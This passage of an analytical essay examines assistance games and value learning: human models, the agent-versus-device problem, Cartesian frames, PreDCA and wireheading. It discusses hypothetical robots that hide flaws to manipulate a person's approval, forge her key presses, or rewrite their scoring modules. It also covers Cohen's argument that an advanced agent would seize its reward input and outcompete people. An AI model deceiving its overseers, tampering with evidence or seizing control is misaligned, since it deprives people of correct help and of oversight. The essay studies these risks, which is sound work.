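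Taylor objected that nobody had proposed such an agent as a good way to learn human values, and Armstrong replied that the reconstruction was not what the essay meant. Paul Christiano argued that a Bayesian agent would have a single model, in which a person's wishes are hidden causes of what she does. If such an agent learns from her words when it shouldn't, it must have overlooked its own influence on them, so it has no reason to try to influence them.

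The house example can test these positions. The table shows how three robots value a single manipulative house at even odds. All three value building openly at 8.

| How the robot models her | When it expects her to approve | What it infers from approval | Value of the manipulative house |
|---|---|---|---|
| one model: she plays optimally | only under θ1 | θ1 is true | 5.5 |
| two models: P predicts that she cannot see the flaws, Q assumes optimal play | always | θ1 is true | 11 |
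| one model: she cannot see the flaws | always | nothing | −44.5 |

Armstrong's fear applies to the robot with two models. It hides the flaws in the first house because it knows that she will approve and that it will then count her approval as proof that she likes manipulation. The robot that expects optimal play has no such motive. When it hides flaws, it believes she will tear the house down if she minds. Christiano is therefore right that a false model alone gives the robot no reason to deceive her, but she still ends up with three dangerous houses.

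The robot in the last row avoids both problems. It knows she would approve either way, so her approval carries no information about θ, and the risk of −100 outweighs the chance of 11. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. If a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes, and its choice doesn't depend on what she wants, her behaviour carries no information about her reward function.

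The three examples therefore count against a robot that assumes optimal play and against one whose predictions conflict with its interpretations, but not against every robot that tries to infer a person's goal. A commenter on Armstrong's essay reported that Hadfield-Menell was already planning work on robots that would consider hypotheses about a person's reward function and psychology together.

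### A CIRL game with a toddler

Even a single accurate model is of limited use if the person's behaviour depends only weakly on anything that could count as her goal. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this by asking the reader to imagine being the robot in a CIRL game with a toddler. They say the toddler may be too irrational to count as optimizing anything, or may be optimizing something based on a picture of the world that the robot can see makes no sense, as when he wants someone to fetch the moon. The robot can also make him seem to want almost anything by setting up the questions in the right way.

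Suppose the toddler always asks for whichever drink the robot mentions last. A robot that assumes optimal play can get either answer by changing the order, and will believe that the answer shows what the toddler wants. A robot that knows about the habit correctly learns nothing from the answer about which drink to pour. A robot with an accurate model of the woman with circular preferences has the same problem. If she always picks B from B and C, whichever is worth more to her, the robot's odds stay even. The MIRI researchers wanted the robot to remain uncertain in such a case so that it would keep looking for better evidence, but an accurate model of her choices does not guarantee that better evidence exists.

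People manage to look after toddlers. They know a good deal about what children need, and most of that knowledge doesn't come from watching one child's choices. In a CIRL game, such knowledge has to come from the starting beliefs P0 or the human model, both of which the designers supply.

Demski and Garrabrant use the toddler to illustrate the relation between adults and a much more capable machine. They argue that a helper has to be more capable in some sense to be worth having, which seems to imply that the person it helps cannot supervise it very well. The gap between the human as a player and the human as a mechanism grows as robots improve, because a better predictor finds more of the habits and blind spots that optimal play leaves out.

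### Moving the human into the environment

In their main reply, defenders of assistance games drop the assumption that the human plays optimally. As Laidlaw and colleagues explain, Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that if the human follows a fixed policy, finding the robot's best response amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one decision-maker who cannot see the whole state of the world. In this POMDP, the robot is the decision-maker, the human is part of its environment, and θ is the hidden part of the state.

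Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also reduced CIRL to a POMDP, but theirs keeps the human as a player. Its single decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who chooses the robot's action and a rule that assigns the human an action for each value of θ. In the tea-and-coffee game there are four such rules: always press T, always press C, press the key for the drink she wants, or press the other key. With two robot actions, the coordinator has 4 × 2 = 8 options at each step. It looks for the best combination, so it always gives the human a good rule. In Shah and colleagues' version, the designers supply her rule, good or bad, and the robot chooses only between its own two actions.

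Malik and colleagues write out how such an environment behaves. If her policy depends only on the state and θ, the probability that she takes action a^H and that the world moves from (s, θ) to (s′, θ′), when the robot takes action a^R, is

T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) × 1[θ′ = θ] × π^H(a^H | s, θ).

The middle factor is 1 if θ stays the same and 0 if it changes. The last factor is the human policy, which can be as irrational as the designers like.

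This corrects the false assumption behind all three examples. The designers can supply a policy that gives up on puzzles unless it gets a hint, and the robot will give one. If they supply a policy that approves every house without visible flaws, the robot will build openly. For the woman with circular preferences, they can supply a policy that picks B from B and C under both hypotheses, and her choice will leave the robot's odds even. In each case, the robot uses the same π^H to predict the human and to interpret her, so the two descriptions cannot differ.

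### What the robot loses when she stops being a player

A fixed policy cannot respond to changes in the robot's plan. Malik and colleagues note that if the human takes the robot's beliefs into account when planning, the environment's behavior depends on what the robot intends to do, and the problem is no longer an ordinary POMDP. The human plans this way when she makes one paperclip and one staple because she knows how the robot will interpret them. Designers can write her hint into a fixed policy, but if they then change the robot, the policy will still give hints meant for the old one.

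As a compromise, Malik and colleagues let the human be suboptimal but require her choices to depend on her Q-values, the total reward she can expect after each action given the robot's plan. She may, for example, follow the exponential rule that Jeon and colleagues apply to choices, with Q-values in place of rewards and β again measuring her reliability. She still responds to the robot, and the method still requires far less computation than planning for the coordinator.

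However, it doesn't fix the house example, because Malik and colleagues assume that the human has full information, so her Q-values reflect the hidden flaws. The model allows for random mistakes, but not for her actual mistake, which depends on what she can see. Suppose β is 0.1, which makes her so erratic that she would tear down a perfectly good house worth 10 about 27% of the time. The model gives her a 75% chance of approving a manipulative house under θ1, but only about 1 in 22,000 under θ0. A single approval therefore still moves the robot from even odds to about 16,500 to one in favour of θ1.

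Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend treating the human as a player even when that assumption is inaccurate. They argue that a robot that interprets people's moves as deliberate hints is at least more responsive to what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome. This is their answer to critics who worry that such a robot will go wrong with people who aren't giving hints. The argument is persuasive for their block-building game, where the human can see every block. But in the house example, responding more strongly to the human's approval would only make the robot surer of the wrong conclusion.

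### What the designers still have to supply

The formula for the environment also shows that the reply keeps three assumptions. The human is now part of the world that the robot plans over, but her actions a^H still come from a list that the designers wrote, so a cat on the keyboard is as much of a problem as before unless they model it separately. The middle factor keeps θ fixed, so the model cannot represent a change in what she wants, although the designers could include a state in which the robot has drugged her and a policy describing what she does under the drug. The robot is also given π^H(a^H | s, θ), the link from her wishes to her behaviour.

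The results can depend mostly on what is assumed about that link. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) uses the assistance-game framework to study a robot that has to act before it knows its goal. It assumes that the human later communicates the true reward function completely, which the paper itself calls simplistic. The assumption is reasonable for studying how a robot should behave while it waits, but it gives the robot the information that is hardest to get from a real person.

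Two sets of simulations indicate that an assistant's usefulness depends on getting the link right. In the Minecraft study, Laidlaw and colleagues tested their assistant with the same simulated human they had trained it with, a fixed policy built by imitating recorded players. Alone, the simulated human completed 70.8% of the target house with about 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair completed 79.8%, and the simulated human took about 158 building actions. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tested what happens when the link is wrong, using simulated people who were still learning their own tastes. An assistant that modelled their learning helped with all four suboptimal learning strategies, but one that assumed they already knew what they liked and made only random mistakes could leave them worse off than no assistant.

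A robot cannot work out how a person's choices relate to her wishes just by predicting her very well. A perfect predictor knows what the human will do in every situation, whereas π^H also describes what she would do if she wanted something else. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that more than one combination of a reward function and a way of pursuing it can produce the same behaviour. A woman who likes tea and always chooses what she likes behaves exactly like a woman who hates tea and always chooses what she hates, so more observations cannot separate the two. As the paper's title indicates, preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to separate them either. Designers who fit the human model to data therefore still need some assumption about how choices relate to wishes, and the robot cannot check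 that assumption by predicting people more accurately.

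## Learning who the players are and what game they play

Designers who move the human into the robot's environment must still describe her, and their description may be wrong. Alex Flint points out that the assistance-game programme uses the idea of an agent twice, once when researchers think of their AI systems as agents and again when those systems model humans as agents. Researchers can revise their own model when it stops working, but a robot can revise its model of the human only if its designers have made that model something it can learn.

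The obvious remedy is to let the robot learn the game as well as θ. The objection is that the robot would then need a prior over games, which is as much a stipulation as the single game it replaces.

### A prior over games

Suppose the designers give the robot several candidate games and write G for the one it is actually in. Bayes' rule then gives

P(G, θ | history) ∝ P0(G, θ) × P(history | G, θ).

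The pair (G, θ) works the same way θ did before. The designers have written a larger game with its own fixed list of possibilities and starting probabilities. If they distrust the list, they can add a prior over lists, but wherever they stop adding priors, they will have fixed something in advance.

This is true of every learner, and often it does little harm. In the earlier example, a cat makes half of all key presses, always on T, while the human wants coffee and hits the right key 90% of the time. Suppose the robot starts by giving a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the game in which the cat makes half the presses, and the rest to the game in which the human makes them all. T would come up 90% of the time if the human made every press and wanted tea, but 55% of the time if the cat made half and the human wanted coffee, and 55% is what the robot sees. After about 17 presses, on average, the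 evidence offsets the low starting probability. After 100 presses with 55 T's, the odds are more than 100 trillion to one that there is a cat and that the human wants coffee.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a general result of this kind. Let M be a mixture of hypotheses in which the true one, d*, has starting weight w. For any sequence of events y,

log 1/M(y) − log 1/d*(y) ≤ log 1/w.

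The left side measures how much worse the mixture predicted the whole sequence than a robot that knew the truth from the start. In the cat example, the true hypothesis (a cat, and coffee) has weight 1/2,000, so the total penalty is at most about 11 bits, however many mornings go by. A penalty of one bit means the mixture gave the events half the probability that the truth gave them. In principle, the designers can include every computable hypothesis and give each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the number of bits it takes to write down. No real machine can compute this mixture, but it shows that a prior can be extremely broad without ruining prediction.

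The regress is therefore an ordinary one for prediction. The designers have to stop somewhere, but if they stop at a broad enough prior, their choice adds only a fixed amount of prediction error, and the robot can learn the rest from data. However, the robot has to pour a drink as well as predict key presses, and the right drink can differ between two hypotheses that predict the same presses.

### What prediction leaves open

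Add a third candidate to the list. The cat still makes half the presses, but the human wants tea and is contrary, so that she presses the key for the drink she doesn't want 90% of the time. The probability of a T is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55,

the same as for a straightforward woman who wants coffee. If the designers initially considered the contrary woman a hundred times less likely, the robot will still consider her exactly a hundred times less likely after a million presses. The bound on prediction holds throughout, since both hypotheses predict equally well.

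Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it includes all her skill and biases. The robot knows her complete policy π and wants to find the pair (p, R) that produced it, where p(R) = π. Their first theorem shows that every reward function is part of some pair that produces π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. Without an assumption about planners, the robot therefore can't use her behaviour to rule out any reward function.

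They also show that, whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function compatible with the evidence makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. A robot that knows nothing about whether she wants tea or coffee can keep its average loss to half the worst case by choosing at random. It pours the wrong drink half the time whichever she prefers, while a robot that always pours tea is wrong every time if she prefers coffee.

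The usual way out of such results is to prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and find three absurd pairs that are about as short as any can be:

- she wants nothing, and her planner produces π regardless;
- she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, slips included, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
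- she hates everything she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can build each of these from π. No compatible pair can be much shorter than π itself, because applying its planner to its reward function gives back π. A sensible pair must include a lot of detail about human bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if designers found the sensible pair, simplicity would not favour it over (−p, −R), which adds only two minus signs. In that pair, she has the opposite preferences and acts against them.

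The claim that sensible pairs are complex is a conjecture supported by examples. It also depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest of all. The existence of the mirror image is not a conjecture and does not depend on the language, and it is enough to sustain the objection.

The robot in this theorem already knows the states, the human's actions, the dynamics and how she behaves in every state. It lacks only θ and the human model, so learning the rest of the game does not help it separate what she wants from how she pursues it. Observation can correct a poor prior about the cat, provided the prior isn't zero, but not a poor prior about whether she is contrary. The regress therefore ends in an assumption that the robot cannot check against data.

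Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and say that their result is no reason for despair. People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Designers have to work out where a robot could get similar assumptions and how few it needs.

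### Learning what the human believes

One way for the robot to learn what the human believes is to watch her do a task whose goal it already knows. Suppose she orders tea with a key marked T and coffee with a key marked C, and someone has swapped the caps. When she wants tea, she presses the key marked T, which now sends C, and a robot that assumes she understands the keyboard pours coffee. The designers could ask her to order tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday. Since the robot knows what she is trying to get on those days, her presses show what she believes about the keys, and on Wednesday it can pour the drink she means.

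Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They assume that people act nearly optimally for the world as they believe it to be. The dynamics T of the real world may differ from the person's internal dynamics, written T_φ, which describe what she expects each action to do. She follows the exponential rule again, choosing action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where her Q-value, the total reward she expects, is

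Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T_φ,

and V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over her actions. The algorithm watches her perform tasks with known rewards R and looks for the φ that makes her actions most probable.

A single task is not enough to infer what a person believes her actions do. If she only ever tries to reach one target, her moves may fit the theory that she expects every move to take her there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks and look for one set of beliefs that explains her moves in all of them. They can also restrict the search to beliefs in which each action has an effect that some action really could have.

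In one simulation, a user steered an object with arrow keys. The keys controlled its acceleration, but the user believed they controlled its speed and that the object had no inertia, so the user kept overshooting the target. The algorithm recovered exactly these beliefs. In another simulation, the user's direction buttons were scrambled. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could not find the user's reward function, but it succeeded once it used the beliefs the algorithm had learned.

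Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, the game Du and colleagues later used to test their empowerment copilot. Players tried to land between two flags, which could be in any of nine places, giving nine tasks with known goals. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with assistance, in an order that varied between people. The system assisted each player using beliefs learned from earlier participants' unassisted play. When the player pressed a button, the system computed where she expected the press to take the craft and chose the real action that would bring it closest to there.

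The players had acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did, and seemed to underestimate gravity. With assistance, they landed more often and crashed less often, both significantly (p < 0.0001). On a seven-point scale, they rated whether their "intended actions" were carried out at 2.75 without assistance and 5.25 with it. When the question left out the word "intended", the ratings were 4.83 and 5.50, and the difference was not significant. One would expect this from a system that overrides people's key presses to carry out their intentions.

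The study is small, and it compares assistance only with no assistance. Assisted craft also flew 30% slower, so an assistant that just slowed everything down might have achieved part of the improvement. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to work with. The assistant could still be useful in that case, but T_φ would describe how people plan rather than what they believe.

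The robot learns one part of the human model here, the player's beliefs, and the designers supply the rest. They tell it who the player is, which six actions she has, how the real game works and what she wants during training. They also assume that her beliefs stay the same and that she acts on them almost optimally. In principle the algorithm can work without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that the beliefs are then usually too difficult to learn. In their simulation, a method that learned rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than theirs. They link this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis. Outside a game, someone has to make sure that the person really wants the goal set in the training task.

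### Telling agents from devices

Reddy and colleagues' robot knows that a person is holding the controls. A robot that watches a key go up and down may first have to find out whether anything with a goal is pressing it. Orseau and colleagues treat this as a choice between two descriptions. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent is something that acts to achieve a goal. If the two start at even odds, the probability that a system is an agent is

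P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g),

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that a mixture of agents and a mixture of devices give to what it did.

They tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each move a device made depended on its previous move and whatever was in front of it. An agent headed for one of the balloons but occasionally made mistakes. The table gives the negative logarithm of M_d and M_g, so a lower number means a better fit.

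| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

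The triangle that went straight to a balloon had a gap of 7, which means odds of about a thousand to one. The clumsy route still counts as an agent's, because a reactive rule would have been very unlikely to reach that balloon.

Whether the triangle that switched goals counts as an agent depends on the prior. Its score of 30.3 comes from a mixture that lets agents switch goals. If agents have to keep one goal throughout, the score is 92.1 and the triangle counts as a device. A person who orders tea, remembers that she slept badly and asks for coffee instead would also count as a device under this stricter prior.

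A very broad prior causes the opposite problem. If the devices include every computable rule, some of them contain a planner with a goal, so a device can imitate any agent with a program that is longer by only a fixed amount. This puts a ceiling on the odds in favour of an agent, however long the robot watches. The breadth that made the regress harmless for prediction therefore weakens the test for whether something is a player. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also gives less weight to hypotheses that need more computing time, which would penalise a device for the planning it does inside.

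Their method also assumes "a clearly identified system" whose inputs and outputs are known. It can test whether the thing pressing the keys is an agent, but only after someone has decided which presses belong to that thing.

### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out two weaknesses in this approach. First, when a system makes a single choice between two options, such as T and C, its behavior is so simple that attributing a goal to it can't shorten the description. Second, the test uses only what a system actually does, so it can mistake an object that serves a purpose by chance for an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for reducing the flow, but its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

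They define an agent, roughly, as something that would change its behaviour if it learned that its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability

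0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has time to learn this, going left becomes the better choice and the mouse switches.

The same kind of experiment shows what the mouse wants. The mouse also adapts to the ice. If the floor usually sent it the wrong way, it would aim for the opposite side. To test whether it cares about its position for its own sake, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into algorithms that use experimental results to draw a diagram of the game, showing which variables are decisions, which are goals and which decisions go with which goals. They prove that the diagram is correct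 under five assumptions.

In the kitchen, the designers could swap what the two keys do and tell the human. Suppose the cat makes half the presses, always on the left-hand key because it is warm, and she wants coffee. While the left-hand key means tea, it gets 55% of the presses. Once it means coffee, it gets

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95%.

If she had made every press, the share would have risen by 80 percentage points, from 10% to 90%. It rose by 40 points, so she makes half of them. Establishing this by passive observation would have required a theory of how the cat behaves, but the experiment requires only knowing how reliable she is and that the cat ignores what the keys mean.

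The cat would also pass the test. If the designers cool the left-hand key and warm the right-hand one, the cat moves to the right-hand key. By this definition it is an agent whose goal is warmth, and the diagram gives the robot no basis for serving the woman rather than the cat.

The proof rests on demanding assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change, which again assumes optimal play. A woman who presses the left-hand key out of habit after a bad night would not adapt on those mornings, so the test would not identify her as an agent. The experimenter must also be able to set each part of the world at will and make sure that the agents learn of it, which is much harder with people's lives than in software, where it is easy. Finally, the answer depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the true goal is missing from the list, the algorithm labels that goal's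 causes as goals instead.

Kenton and colleagues also tried their method on an assistance game, where it wrongly assigns both the human's and the robot's decisions to a single agent. The method tells agents apart by their goals, and the human and the robot share a goal. They hope to correct this in later work, perhaps by using what each player knows and remembers. With one human the error matters less, because the robot knows which decisions are its own and can attribute the others to the human. In a household where several people want the same thing, the robot would have no way to tell them apart.

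### One world, many splits

The dependence on variables suggests that the line around the human may not be a fact that the robot can discover. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) starts from this possibility. It defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of ways the agent can be, E is the set of ways its environment can be, and · takes one element of each and returns a world. A small frame can be written as a matrix with a row for each element of A and a column for each element of E.

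Suppose the robot pours whatever the keyboard sends, and a cat lying on the keyboard makes it send T regardless of what the human presses. If the worlds differ only in which drink arrives, her frame is

| | Cat off the keyboard | Cat on the keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| **She presses T** | tea | tea |
| **She presses C** | coffee | tea |

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* calls an outcome ensurable if some row contains only that outcome, preventable if some row doesn't contain it, and controllable if it is both. The human can ensure tea by pressing T. She can't prevent it, because the second row also contains tea, so she doesn't control which drink she gets. If the robot shuts the cat out, the second column disappears and she can control which drink she gets.

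Swapping the table's rows and columns gives the cat's frame. The cat can ensure tea by lying down but cannot ensure coffee, because she may press T. A third frame treats everything that touches the keyboard as one agent. It has a single column and four rows, one for each combination of her press and the cat's position, so this agent controls the drink completely. The introduction constructs similar frames from a person with an umbrella and the weather. In one, the person and the weather act as a team that decides everything. In another, the agent is a bystander who has a single row and decides nothing.

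All these frames correctly describe the same mornings, though they differ on whether "the user" is in control. The mathematics shows how the frames are related and what each agent could bring about, but it doesn't determine which frame to use. Utilities and facts about what an agent actually does are added later, if at all. Each frame also assumes that its agent is free to choose any row, so a robot could not derive a frame from deterministic physical laws alone. A CIRL game contains one such split from the start, and the theory lets designers state precisely which split they have chosen.

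### Looking for the user in physics

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance, is meant to select the right agent by its causal relation to the robot. It builds on the theory in Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. In that theory, a hypothesis covers both the physical state of the world and facts about computations, and different hypotheses can describe the physical world in different terms. The theory's "bridge transform" determines, roughly, which programs the physical universe is running. Kosoy adds a mathematical test of whether a program is an agent and, if so, what its utility function is.

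PreDCA applies these tools to each hypothesis the robot considers. It first looks for the robot's precursors, the agents that could have prevented the robot from existing. It then classifies them and discards the hypothesis if any are clearly not humans, animals or earlier AIs, because a world with such precursors is probably a hostile simulation meant to mislead the robot. Otherwise it decides which precursors are human, combines their utility functions and acts on the result.

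To serve one user rather than everyone who could have prevented its creation, the robot looks for the precursor with the closest causal connection to it. Kosoy measures this connection by how much one party's actions reveal about what the other observes. The user can see every symbol the robot displays, but the robot's sensors do not register every signal from the user's brain, so information flows more freely from robot to user than from user to robot.

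PreDCA is the most ambitious attempt to do without a given game, since nobody has to mark out a keyboard or list the human's actions. But it still has to tell humans from other precursors, because a cat that could have chewed through the developers' cables might well count as a precursor. Kosoy suggests a rough model of humans based on neuroscience but has no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, which would need ideas from outside computer science. The definition of a precursor also has a gap. If a hypothesis already implies that someone creates the robot, asking what would have happened if they hadn't may produce a contradiction instead of an answer. Kosoy also expects the utility function of an agent of limited intelligence to be somewhat ambiguous, and suggests settling the ambiguity arbitrarily or cautiously. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, and an arbitrary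 choice is risky because one of their alternatives is the exact opposite of what the person wants.

### Whether there is a player to find

All these methods look for something with goals. Flint doubts that this is the right thing to look for, and gives the example of a machine that is supposed to help a rainforest. The plants and animals in a rainforest spend much of their energy competing, so it is hard to see the rainforest as pursuing a goal. Yet clearing a large area of trees plainly harms it, and preventing the clearing helps. Humans, Flint argues, are also only approximately agents. If a rainforest can be helped without being an agent, perhaps a person should also be helped in some way that doesn't depend on finding their goals.

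Rohin Shah finds the example unconvincing. He thinks helping something only makes sense if one sees it as pursuing a goal. To the extent that "help the rainforest" makes sense, it means working out what the rainforest is trying to do and assisting with that. Someone might also use the phrase to mean doing what environmentalists want, but that would be serving human wishes.

Flint replies with the example of a tree. It seems obvious that we can help a tree by bringing it water and nutrients, cleaning the parasites off its bark and cutting away the dead branches, but much less obvious that the tree has goals. Shah answers that a tree takes in water and produces fruit and seeds in a way that wouldn't happen at random, and that helping it means making it more successful at this. Flint accepts that this is one way to help a living thing but suspects that there is another that doesn't use the idea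 of an agent, though Flint admits to not knowing what it is.

Shah's argument is the stronger one in the case of the tree. Pouring water on a tree counts as help because of what the tree does with the water, whereas pouring water on a stone doesn't. The tree also adapts in the way that Kenton and colleagues require, since it will grow towards a lamp that someone has moved. But treating the tree as pursuing a goal doesn't settle which goal it pursues. A gardener can tend it for the largest crop or for the longest life, and the way it grows doesn't show which of these it is "trying" to achieve. The rainforest is a harder case because the beetle in the bark is pursuing something too. In both cases the helper supplies a view of what matters, much as the designers of an assistance game do.

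Shah also concedes that a reward function may fit a rainforest badly, and that the assistance-game programme might be extended from agents to what Flint calls optimizing systems, parts of the universe that move predictably towards a small set of target configurations. However, as Kenton and colleagues note, Flint's definition doesn't specify which part of such a system is the agent and which is its environment. Such an extension would cover trees and forests, but it would lose the boundary around the player, which the robot needs to know whom it is helping.

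### Where the information is

Flint's second argument applies to any plan in which an AI examines one part of the world, extracts something from it and then acts on the whole. Suppose someone wants to build a machine that will benefit a rainforest and all the people and animals in it, and proposes to learn what "benefit" means by studying one person's toe. Flint argues that the plan will fail even if they study the toe for ages, simulate it and let it reach equilibrium with itself, because the information isn't in the toe. It doesn't seem to be in a rabbit either, even if the rabbit has a very long time to reflect. Many people think it is in a human brain, and Flint asks them to explain how it came to be there and nowhere else.

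The question gets harder further back in time. If an adult's brain contains the information, a child's brain might too, since one grows into the other. By the same reasoning, one could simulate development from an embryo, a strand of human DNA or the DNA of a distant ancestor. Flint thinks intentions form through contact with the world, so a scan of someone's younger self would have missed much of what later shaped them.

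One commenter objects that a toe may contain more information than Flint thinks. An advanced enough AI might infer general relativity from a few frames of a falling apple, and might likewise infer a good deal about human values from a toe. The danger would then be that the toe contains too much information, and the AI picks out values other than the ones people expected. Flint replies that the missing information is more basic than a list of values, and includes whether values are the right thing to extract.

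The argument is strongest against a machine that scans a person once and then stops observing her. A robot in an assistance game keeps observing her, and can learn from how she responds to things new to both of them. But CIRL keeps θ fixed, as if everything she will ever want were settled before the first move. This is close enough for someone ordering breakfast, but it is a strong, undefended assumption about people when applied to Flint's machine, which will decide the future of a whole ecosystem.

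The embryo example also leads back to the regress. Simulating an embryo growing up requires simulating a womb, parents, a language and a school, and different surroundings would produce an adult with different wishes. Whoever runs the simulation has to choose the surroundings and cannot determine from the embryo which ones to choose.

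## Evidence the robot can tamper with

The cat spoils the key record by accident, but the robot has a stake in what the record contains, and nothing in a real kitchen stops it from pressing a key itself. CIRL leaves out this possibility. A physical robot, however, reads her action from a sensor or a log file, and both are part of the world it acts on. Wireheading means seizing or altering the source of reward or evidence instead of achieving what that source represents.

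### Scoring a plan with the present function

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski separates an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. The easy problem arises for an agent that chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward. Suppose the tea robot contains a scoring module that takes in each morning's outcome and outputs the probability that the human got the drink she wanted. She has just pressed T, so pouring tea would score 0.9. The robot could also rewrite the module to output 10 whatever happens, and then pour nothing.

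| Plan | What the module will output afterwards | What the present module gives the predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| pour tea | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| rewrite the module, pour nothing | 10 | 0 |

An agent that chooses actions using the middle column rewrites the module. Its designers could punish it for touching the module, but they would have to anticipate every form of tampering, and the agent keeps getting smarter while the module stays the same.

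Daniel Dewey's observation-utility agent chooses by the last column. It predicts what each plan would lead to and scores the prediction with the module as it stands now. The predicted outcome may include a rewritten module, but the current module gives no points for that. If U is the current scoring function and U′ is the function the module will hold after plan p, the first agent maximizes E[U′(outcome) | p] and Dewey's agent maximizes E[U(outcome) | p]. A plan can change U′ but not U, because the agent is already using U to compare the plans. Dewey's agent also has a reason to protect the module, since a robot with a rewritten one would stop making the right drinks.

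U can include uncertainty about the goal if it averages over the possible values of θ:

U(outcome) = Σ P(θ | evidence) × R(outcome; θ).

Demski therefore counts CIRL among the observation-utility approaches. The CIRL robot never receives a reward signal that it could learn to predict and then seize. It has R from the definition of the game and scores each plan using R and its beliefs about θ.

The robot also has to use those beliefs properly. *Value learners & wireheading* warns about a robot that scores its actions with the utility function it expects to have later. If the updates to that function come from people the robot can influence, the robot may gain by steering the updates. As in the house example, a robot with one accurate model has no such motive, because it knows when it has pressed the key itself.

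### Why the problem comes back

The CIRL robot has no reason to alter R, but it may have a reason to alter what R refers to. "What the human wants" is a pointer to values, an indirect description of the goal that the robot has to trace to something in the world. Demski points out that designers have to define how much the human likes a plan, and that the robot can usually manipulate whatever they choose.

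Suppose the right drink is defined as the one on the last line of the key record. The robot considers the plan "press T, then pour tea" and scores it with its present function. The plan gets full marks, although it leaves the function unchanged. In this case, which is the hard problem of wireheading, scoring with the present function gives no protection because the function depends on the key record, and the plan changes that record.

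One response is to build an approval-directed agent, which chooses each action by how much a human would approve of it and does not plan ahead to raise her total approval. She would presumably disapprove of the robot pressing her keys. But the robot then depends on a learned model of her judgement, which may be wrong, and Demski sees no obvious way for such agents to compete with agents that plan.

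If the designers could write "the drink she wants" directly into R, the record would matter to the robot only as evidence, and forging it would be pointless. Most goals are too hard to specify this way, so the robot has to learn what its goal refers to.

### A message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never separate a message from what it refers to. If people send a large reward to show that something about the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them.

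In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Two models explain every reward so far. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding paper showing a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent drops the distal model. From then on, it can get the most reward by controlling what the camera sees.

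Cohen's conclusion depends on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the two models costs it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control over its reward.
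6. It can beat less capable opponents, such as the people who try to stop it, in any contest it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to run the test, and the last two lead from the result to disaster. Cohen expects the agent to spend all the energy it can get on guarding the camera, including energy that people need to grow food.

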